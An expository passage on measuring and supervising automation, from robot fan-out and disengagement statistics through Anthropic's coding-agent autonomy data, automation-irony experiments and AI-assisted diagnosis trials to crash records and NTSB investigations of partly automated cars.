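| 2 | 32% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 |

With six robots, the average wait is longer than the help itself. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the wait to the formula:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{wait time}} + 1$$

A wait of 5.7 minutes gives a fan-out of about 3, so six robots are too many. With four robots, the wait is 2.6 minutes and the formula gives a fan-out of 4, the number she is running. Four robots also leave her some spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

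Cummings and Mitchell simulated a mission in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences, rerouted them when something unexpected happened and sometimes armed and fired the weapons. Including wait times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them, rather than because of queues. Even when the drones were so automated that the operator mostly handled exceptions, which should largely prevent queues, the predicted capacity was 36% lower. Those reductions would cut a predicted fan-out of six robots to two and just under four, respectively. Cummings and Mitchell treat even these reduced predictions as upper limits. An alarm would shorten some of the waits, but only for faults that the machine can detect.

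### Miles per disengagement

The best-known record of this kind for self-driving cars comes from California, which adopted rules in 2014 that required companies testing the cars on public roads to report *disengagements*. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves its self-driving mode because the technology has failed or the test driver has to take over for safety. Dividing the miles driven by the number of disengagements gives a kind of neglect time, measured in distance.

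People often used this figure to rank companies, but it can put them in the wrong order. The numbers below are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban miles | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Suburban disengagements | 2 | 16 |
| City-centre miles | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| City-centre disengagements | 80 | 40 |
| Miles per disengagement, overall | 1,220 | 1,786 |

Company A's cars go twice as far between disengagements as the other company's on both kinds of road, but its overall figure is about a third lower because it does most of its testing in the city centre. A company that looks for difficult streets to find faults will therefore seem worse than one that avoids them.

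The count also depends on judgement. Suppose a test driver takes over because a cyclist wobbles. To decide whether safety required the takeover, the company must estimate what the car would have done next. If one company counts every cautious takeover and another counts only those where a simulation ends in a crash, their figures measure different things.

The figure becomes even less useful once nobody is in the driver's seat. When a person answers a car's question remotely, its self-driving mode stays on, so a car could have no disengagements and still need help several times a day.

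### The people behind driverless taxis

Remote assistants advise the car but don't drive it, as in SAE's example of the empty bag. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance on remote assistance (2026) also covers measuring assistants' performance and designing their screens, but the announcement of the guidance doesn't give a number of cars per assistant. Shanghai's staffing rule for test vehicles doesn't show how many assistants a mature service would need either.

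Fan-out gives a rough estimate of how many cars one assistant can serve. If a taxi needs three minutes of help after every two hours of driving, one assistant could in theory serve $(120+3)/3 = 41$ cars. But taxis in the same city often run into the same problem at the same time. Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 40 cars need help at once. One assistant would take two hours to help them all, and the average car would wait almost an hour, perhaps while blocking a junction. To keep waits short on such days, a company has to employ extra assistants who have little to do on most other days.

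This standby time is part of the human effort. If one assistant is on duty for every 20 driverless cars, each car uses three minutes of human time per hour, and the automation share is 95%. The company may also need one person for every ten cars to clean them, charge them and fetch any that get stuck. If a taxi driver would otherwise have done that work during her shift, the share falls to 85%.

### How long AI agents work alone

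Companies that sell AI agents can collect similar records on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses logs from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It measures how long each turn lasts, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed, but the longest turns have grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat.

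Turn length has the same weakness as the neglect time of a slow robot. It depends on speed, so a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn. Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth, with no jump when new models came out, and suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed, along with product improvements.

Anthropic also concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people nearly five hours. Anthropic partly acknowledges that this comparison is weak. METR's figure measures how long a person would need, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent works, and an agent might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes. A user whose agent fails half the time also has good reason to supervise it.

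By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. In the logs, people who have used it for fewer than 50 sessions choose this in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions choose it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

According to Anthropic, experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. This is plausible, since someone who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions however they supervise it. Many interruptions also don't indicate a fault. Users provided missing technical information or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 7% they had enough help to continue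 by themselves.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and does this more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35%, is to offer a choice between approaches. Counting only interruptions would miss most of this human involvement.

### Who makes the decisions

A person can steer an agent closely without interrupting it, by giving precise instructions at the start. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) therefore counts decisions to measure human involvement. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do and what counts as finished, while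 execution decisions concern details such as which files to change and which commands to run.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions itself.

These percentages weight every decision equally, so choosing which product to build counts as much as setting a deadline. They also credit each decision to either Claude or the user, even when the split is unclear, as when Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks one. That would be level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer narrows the options and the person chooses. The study also excludes non-interactive use, in which programs run the agent with nobody in the conversation. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial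 share of activity, and people probably make fewer of the decisions there.

Whether experts seem to supervise more closely than novices can depend on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. In the study, each prompt sets off about five actions when the user is a novice at the task and about 12 when the user is an expert. Suppose that novices interrupt 5% of turns and experts 9%, which are the rates for new and experienced users of Claude Code (not the same groups as the study's novices and experts). Experts would then interrupt nearly twice as often per turn, but only 0.75 times per hundred actions, compared with once for novices.

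Experts' sessions are also about twice as likely as novices' to end in success that can be verified from the log, such as code passing its tests. A few well-chosen instructions may therefore help more than many interruptions.

### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into five types, grouped as *automation* or *augmentation*. In automation, the user hands over a task with little further input. This includes directive conversations, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, such as asking for an edited email and then a more casual version. In augmentation, the user learns something, has Claude check their work, or develops a piece of work with Claude over several rounds.

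Anthropic (2026) reports these shares for Claude.ai, its chat service. The remaining conversations fit neither group.

| Month | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 55% | 41% |
| March 2025 | 55% | 42% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

Changes in the share of directive conversations explain much of the swing. Anthropic (2026), in its full January report, puts that share at 27% in January 2025, 39% in August and 32% in November. Anthropic thinks the underlying trend is still towards automation and that the August figure exaggerated its speed. But augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, to 53%, according to PPC Land.

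The split between automation and augmentation is a poor guide to human effort because it is based on the style of a conversation. A user who asks for one translation and then spends an hour checking it counts under automation, while one who spends five minutes improving a paragraph with Claude counts under augmentation. The boundary is also unclear, since asking for a more casual email is itself a way of developing a text over several rounds.

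The split also depends on the product. Businesses often connect Claude to their own software, and in September 2025 Anthropic found automation patterns in 77% of that use, compared with about half on Claude.ai. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automation had fallen sharply in business use, even though more coding work was moving there from Claude.ai. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

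Such a move can also distort the figures for chat. Suppose that 45 of 100 chat conversations are automated and that 20 of those 45 move to a coding agent. The automated share of chat falls from 45% to 31% (25 of 80), although people have not taken over any of the automated work.

A later report by Anthropic (2026) compares the products directly, using a model to rate Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5. The average rating is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more of the work on the same tasks in Claude Code. For example, the median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code.

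### What a falling intervention rate can mean

Fewer interventions may mean that the machine has improved, that people are giving it easier tasks or that they have stopped paying attention. According to Anthropic's record of its own employees, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Success would probably not have risen if people had merely stopped paying attention.

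But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the average number of interventions covers all sessions. If every hard session needed eight interventions and every easy one needed two, the average would fall from 5.4 to 3.3 when the proportion of hard sessions dropped from 57% to 22%, even though the agent needed just as much help with each kind. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing the average for each level of difficulty. It also relied on Claude to judge which sessions succeeded.

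Anthropic estimates that in business use, people are involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People may therefore be least involved in the tasks that most need their attention. Approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds of them. Both figures are upper limits, because the model used to make the estimates sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

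Setting a target for fewer interventions makes the problem worse. Suppose a test driver takes over 30 times a month, and a review finds that six of these takeovers prevented a crash. Her manager asks her to halve her takeovers. She can't tell at the time which ones are needed, so the 15 she skips include three that would have prevented a crash. The car's miles per disengagement double, although the car hasn't changed.

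A better record would also include the proportion of dangerous situations in which she stepped in, which in this example falls from 100% to 50%. To calculate it, somebody has to search the periods when nobody intervened for moments when somebody should have. A software company can do this by reviewing a sample of its agents' logs, often before the mistakes do much harm, but on the road the missed interventions may already have caused crashes.

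## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Driving logs can show that nobody took over before a crash, but rarely why. Experimenters can find out by making a machine fail on purpose and recording what its supervisor does. Much of this research tests an argument about industrial control rooms that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983.

### Why better machines may need better operators

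*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to replace them. The designer automates every task he can and leaves the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a process smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects, making it swing up and down. After years of watching the controller, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. When she has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so if the temperature swings, she can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or her own adjustments.

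The operator also knows less about the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond to an alarm within a minute doesn't have that time.

Watching the computer isn't easy either. The company installed it because it makes decisions faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, so she can't check each decision as it happens. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks, the controller may pump in more water to keep the level steady, and the gauge will look normal until the pump can't keep up.

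Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. A company might not notice this at first, because its first supervisors learned their skills on manual plants, but their successors will lack that experience.

The argument is much weaker for machines that can stop safely by themselves, which an aircraft in flight can't do. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and a level 4 car does something similar when it pulls onto the shoulder.

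### Four reasons for missing a failure

Bainbridge's argument combines several mechanisms, which call for different remedies. The first is a decline in *vigilance*, the ability to keep looking for a rare event. Bainbridge overstates this decline in claiming that people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer tick round a blank dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. They still noticed most of them, although missing a quarter of the faults in a reactor would be unacceptable.

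An operator can also be wide awake but lack *situation awareness*, the knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Endsley and Kiris studied this in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the program failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Giving people more control reduced the problem. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people were receiving the information without working through it.

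*Over-reliance* is trusting a machine more than its accuracy justifies. An operator might do nothing because no alarm has sounded, or follow the machine's bad advice even though the evidence against it is on her screen. Better eyesight or more alertness wouldn't prevent these errors, because they come from misplaced trust.

Loss of skill is the slowest of the four to develop. A 2014 study by Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. With the automation switched off, the pilots still flew fairly well by hand, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Bainbridge may therefore have been more right about the loss of mental skills than about the loss of manual ones. But the study had no comparison group of pilots who had kept flying manually, so it can't show that automation caused the difference.

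### The trade-off between routine work and failures

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested whether higher levels of automation make these problems worse. They ranked the levels within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step.

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
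|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Wickens calls this trade-off between routine work and breakdowns the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The evidence is less consistent for breakdowns than for routine work. Of the nine experiments that tested a breakdown, five showed worse performance with more automation, three showed little or no relationship and one showed an improvement.

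The correlations also describe how consistently performance changed, not by how much, and a designer needs the size of the change. Suppose that a higher level of automation saves $s$ minutes on a routine task but costs an extra $L$ minutes when the machine fails. It saves time overall if the probability of failure is below

$$\frac{s}{s+L}$$

If automation saves 2 minutes on a routine task but adds 200 minutes when the machine fails, it saves time overall only if the machine fails on fewer than about 1% of tasks. $L$ can't be estimated from the meta-analysis.

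It found that the trade-off seemed especially steep between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses what to do. Six experiments compared levels on either side of that boundary, and the correlation between level of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of the six had tested a breakdown, so the correlation is not decisive.

The flight experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports the same conclusion. In one arrangement, a computer found and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. Making the final decision may therefore have kept them more alert, but a faster response doesn't prove that they would choose better targets.

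On average, each increase in the level of automation improved routine performance and worsened performance when the automation broke down, so these results don't establish that a middle level is best.

### Do the results apply to real control rooms?

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of those four recruited military personnel but gave them tasks outside their expertise. Only one of the four, which used air traffic controllers, tested performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant difference between levels of automation.

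*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. More automation didn't significantly affect workload or performance during a failure, and situation awareness rose instead of falling.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, object that the experiment tested a failure in the plant rather than a failure of the automation. A valve broke, but the computer system that helped crews through test procedures kept working throughout. It would not be surprising if a working aid helped a crew deal with a broken valve.

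The study also had only eight crews. With that number, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average effect is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable loss of performance. Every run also involved a valve that stayed open, so crews may have expected the fault after seeing it once.

A small sample less easily explains the rise in situation awareness, and for this result Wickens and colleagues criticise the measure. It asked operators how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings also suggested that higher automation left them more out of the loop, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

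Bainbridge's worry covers any rare fault that an operator must handle after a long quiet period, and faults in the plant matter at least as much as faults in the software. The experiment gives some reason to think that trained crews with a reliable aid can cope with plant faults. It doesn't show how they would cope if the aid itself gave a wrong instruction, so the criticism of the aid is fair when applied to aid failures. Wickens and colleagues agree that this question is still open for complex workplaces.

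### Taking back control of a car

Driving researchers have run far more of these tests. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected average takeover times from 129 studies of systems at SAE level 2 or above. Takeover time runs from the critical event or the car's request until the driver responds. The averages had a mean of about 2.7 seconds and ranged from under one second to almost 20.

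At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.7 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel at that point may still have to work out what is wrong.

Drivers took longer to take over from the car if they were holding a device or doing a visual task such as reading. They were faster when the car alerted them with a sound or a vibration than when it used only a visual signal or none. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, which matters because drivers in their first real emergency won't have had that practice. Age had no consistent effect.

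Drivers also responded faster in urgent situations, so a driver who takes over slowly may have been able to act sooner. If she has plenty of time, she may finish her sentence before taking over. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend separating drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

An average takeover time also hides the slowest drivers. If nine drivers take 2.5 seconds each and a tenth driver takes 12, the average is under 3.5 seconds, but a seven-second warning is too short for one driver in ten. In their talk *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that collisions are the outliers in these distributions and that their analysis covered takeover time but not takeover quality.

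A quick response can even indicate a poor takeover. In a simulator experiment that Gold and colleagues published in 2013, drivers had either five or seven seconds to avoid an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster but generally made worse manoeuvres. A driver who swerves after one second without checking her mirrors has a short takeover time but may hit the car beside her.

Drivers are supposed to watch the road at level 2, but they may not do so. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on, while others did not, and that findings on workload also conflicted. Differences in what drivers do with their spare attention may explain some of the disagreement. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated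 driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, found that situation awareness is worse than in manual driving when drivers turn to other tasks.

### Checking an AI's answers

A person who reviews an AI's diagnosis usually has more than a few seconds to decide, but she can still rely on it too much or overrule it when it is right. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

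In a hypothetical example, an AI tool reads 90 out of 100 scans correctly, and a doctor working alone reads 80 correctly. When she works with the tool, she overrules it 15 times. She corrects five of its ten errors but replaces ten right answers with wrong ones, so together they get 85 right, which is more than she gets alone but fewer than the tool does. Her review improves on the tool's result only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

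Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person and an AI working together tended to outperform either one alone when the person was better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. Results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, but these made up only about a tenth of the results. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's language models. Stronger models would presumably lead people to add errors in more pairs, unless people also get better at recognizing when to leave the AI's answer alone.

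More recent experiments have tested whether people catch a language model's mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had been trained to use AI diagnosed six written cases with the help of a model's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors whose recommendations had no deliberate errors. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the average on those cases was about 62%. Training and the freedom to ignore the advice therefore didn't fully protect the doctors from the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

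Using AI might also weaken the skills that people need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They measured how often experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in examinations without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

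The fall fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study is observational and can't show that AI caused it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so it can't rule out some other change that affected all the centres. It also can't separate lost skill from lost effort, because doctors used to AI's help might look less carefully on days without it. It covered only 19 doctors and couldn't show whether their detection rate would recover.

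An Anthropic experiment published in 2026 studied how people learn new skills rather than how they lose existing ones. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, either with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. People who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better than those who let it write the code. Someone who starts her career by supervising an agent could therefore fail to learn a skill in the first place.

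### Remedies

Many cars now try to keep drivers attentive by tracking their eyes or checking for hands on the wheel, but attentive drivers can still fail to intervene. In a test-track study that Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 participants supervised a car that drove itself very reliably until it failed to avoid a bag or a stationary car in its lane. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 crashed while looking at the obstacle, although some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Many apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle, which a camera tracking their eyes could not detect.

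Another remedy is to give the task back to the person now and then. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, some participants took over an automated task for ten minutes mid-session. Afterwards they noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had only watched. This is a simple form of *adaptive allocation*, which moves work between person and machine as conditions change. It has little downside if the person can do the task safely by hand, but giving a busy operator more work could cause the error it is meant to prevent.

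Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that is impractical. Practice can maintain known skills, but simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so operators also need to practise solving unfamiliar problems. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis had trained participants by exposing them to automation failures beforehand, so such training might prevent some of the harm they found.

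A reviewer of AI advice can commit to her own answer before she sees the AI's. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people liked the designs less. Such designs also take extra time. If a doctor reads every scan in full before looking at the AI's diagnosis, the automation share is zero or negative, though accuracy may improve. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance also got worse, because operators made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

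### How far the experiments generalise

Experiments have to make failures much more common than they are in real workplaces. If a machine fails once in 10,000 tasks, researchers need about a million tasks to observe 100 failures. Instead, they usually stage a failure within an hour or two. Participants who know they are in an experiment may be waiting for it, so real supervisors could well be less alert than they are.

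Other differences make people look worse at supervising automation in experiments than they are at work. Students have little experience of the task and no job to lose. Researchers also tend to schedule failures at random, so participants can't learn when the machine is unreliable. A pilot or an air traffic controller may know from experience which conditions make the automation unreliable and watch it more closely in those conditions.

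It is hard to say whether laboratory figures are too high or too low for a particular workplace. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its size, particularly if both students and professionals show it. A simulator study can show that reading slows a driver's takeover from the automation, but estimating the proportion of drivers who would crash on a given road requires data from real crashes.

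Short trials are least useful for studying skill loss, which may take months or years. A hospital could test both the loss and Bainbridge's remedy by randomly assigning some doctors to work one day a week without AI. After a year, it could compare how many adenomas the two groups find when neither uses AI.

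## Crash records and investigations of partly automated cars

To find out whether people crash more often in cars that partly drive themselves, researchers compare police and insurance records for cars with and without level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise.

### Does steering add anything to emergency braking?

Cars with level 2 systems usually also have crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is close, and lane departure prevention, which steers the car back if it drifts. A car with all of these might crash less than an ordinary car only because of the emergency braking. The useful comparison is therefore with cars that have the same crash-avoidance features but no level 2 system.

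Two linked US organisations, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have made that comparison. HLDI studied insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and for BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. IIHS (2024) reports that Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Nissan's level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMWs and Minis with warning and braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding the level 2 system again brought no significant further reduction. It is doubtful that cruise control caused the extra reduction, because the cars that had it also had more capable emergency braking.

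Insurance claims include many minor low-speed crashes, which could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore looked up the same models in police crash records from 17 states for 2013 to 2022. She counted only crashes that a level 2 system might prevent, in which the car hit the one in front or unintentionally left its lane. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

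Each ratio in the table is the crash rate for cars with the level 2 system divided by the rate for cars with only the relevant crash-avoidance feature. A ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Crash type | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Rogue, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
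| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had modestly lower crash rates on motorways than Rogues without it, but the gap was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system and its lane centring works only behind another car. Something else about those cars or their owners therefore probably explains the gap. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since they were more common on Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and the gap in lane departure crashes was largest in the dark. Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

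It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that the systems have no effect. Cicchino knew which cars had a system but not when drivers switched it on. If drivers use it for a fraction $u$ of their miles, and it multiplies the crash risk by $r$ while it is on, the ratio for all miles is

$$1 - u + ur$$

In one study that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers used their system on 8% to 20% of motorway miles on average. If the system is on for 20% of miles, the top of the BMW interval, 1.17, corresponds to $r = 1.85$. A system that prevented every crash while it was on would give 0.8, which is still above the bottom of the interval, 0.68. The BMW result is therefore compatible both with a system that prevents every lane departure crash while it is on and with one that nearly doubles their rate.

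The possible benefit is also limited, because only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were of these types and happened on interstates, the country's main motorways. A system that drivers used for half of their interstate miles could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

HLDI's newest study, from March 2026, covers Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance Claims* (2026) notes that the average claim became more expensive, partly because sensors are expensive to replace. The most comprehensive bundle in IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* includes adaptive cruise control but not lane centring, so the study strengthens the case for crash-avoidance features but doesn't test level 2 systems. Recent level 2 systems may well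 be better than the ones in the 2024 study, but these comparisons don't show it.

### How easy roads flatter a system

Manufacturers know when their systems are on, so their figures avoid one of Cicchino's problems. But these figures, like miles per disengagement, depend on the mix of roads, and people use the systems mostly on safer roads. Interstates accounted for 26% of miles driven in the US in 2021 but only 10% of crashes, so other roads had about 3.2 times as many crashes per mile.

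Suppose a system causes 20% more crashes than ordinary driving on every type of road, but people use it mostly on motorways. The table assumes 100 million miles of each kind of driving and one crash per million motorway miles without the system.

| | Ordinary driving | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles (millions) | 26 | 90 |
| Motorway crashes | 26 | 108 |
| Miles on other roads (millions) | 74 | 10 |
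| Crashes on other roads | 237 | 38 |
| Crashes per million miles, overall | 2.63 | 1.46 |

The system appears to reduce crashes by 44%, although it is more dangerous on every type of road. An analyst can correct this by applying the system's crash rate on each type of road to the ordinary mix of roads. This gives about 315 crashes per 100 million miles, 20% more than the 263 without the system.

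Tesla's published figures for Autopilot, its older level 2 system, had this problem. Cicchino cites a 2024 reanalysis by Goodall, who adjusted the figures for the amount of motorway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

The confound explains much less of the reduction in collisions that Tesla claims for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a level 2 system that also works on city streets. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the company, quotes a claim of nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers and notes that 42% of FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 report were off the highway. If Tesla's highways are about as safe as interstates, that mix of roads would lower the crash rate by about 27% even if FSD made no difference, while nine times fewer collisions is a reduction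 of 89%.

Other differences could account for much of the rest. Teslas are newer than the average car and have emergency braking, and Cicchino found that warning and braking roughly halved rear-end crashes in the Rogue. Drivers may also switch FSD off when the road becomes difficult. Above all, the figure measures FSD together with a person who corrects it, so it can't show how safe FSD would be alone. In a June 2026 letter to the US road safety regulator about a Reuters investigation, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the analysis behind Tesla's claims weak and misleading.

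Critics' figures should be read with the same care. Motorhead reports that crashes that set off airbags in Teslas using driver assistance rose by 160% on highways and 186% on other roads in the first nine months of 2026, and says crashes grew faster than mileage. The share of FSD miles driven in cities also rose, from 36% to 42%. By the same rough calculation, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by only about 7%, so it is unlikely to explain a large increase in that rate.

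Raw counts are even worse for comparing companies. Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report certain crashes in which a level 2 system was on shortly beforehand. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, while nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each. Much of that gap is probably because some manufacturers find out about more of their crashes than others do. Teslas usually send the company crash data automatically, whereas Ford learned of one fatal crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later.

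### What investigators found about the driver

Two US agencies investigate these crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines causes and makes recommendations, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars and can require recalls.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber hoped the prototype would eventually need no driver, but an employee still had to watch the road, much as a level 2 driver does. The NTSB found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The employee was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

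The NTSB found that the driver was inattentive before the fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands moving the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In a later Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. NHTSA investigated Autopilot for nearly three years and concluded that its checks on driver attention were too weak for the freedom it gave drivers. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and added more warnings through a software update. More crashes followed, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough.

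Two crashes in early 2024 killed three people while Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, was on. BlueCruise uses a camera to check where drivers are looking, which seems better than checking whether they touch the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes what the camera missed.

In San Antonio, a Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph. The Ford's driver had been looking repeatedly at the car's central screen. Ford's BlueCruise system warned a driver after five seconds of looking away, but a brief glance at the road restarted the timer. If a half-second glance was enough, a driver could look away for 4.5 seconds out of every five, or 90% of the time, without a warning. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, tests for a warning once a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds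 in 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count.

In Philadelphia, a driver who had been drinking hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. She was probably using her phone. When investigators had someone hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the driver-monitoring system recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

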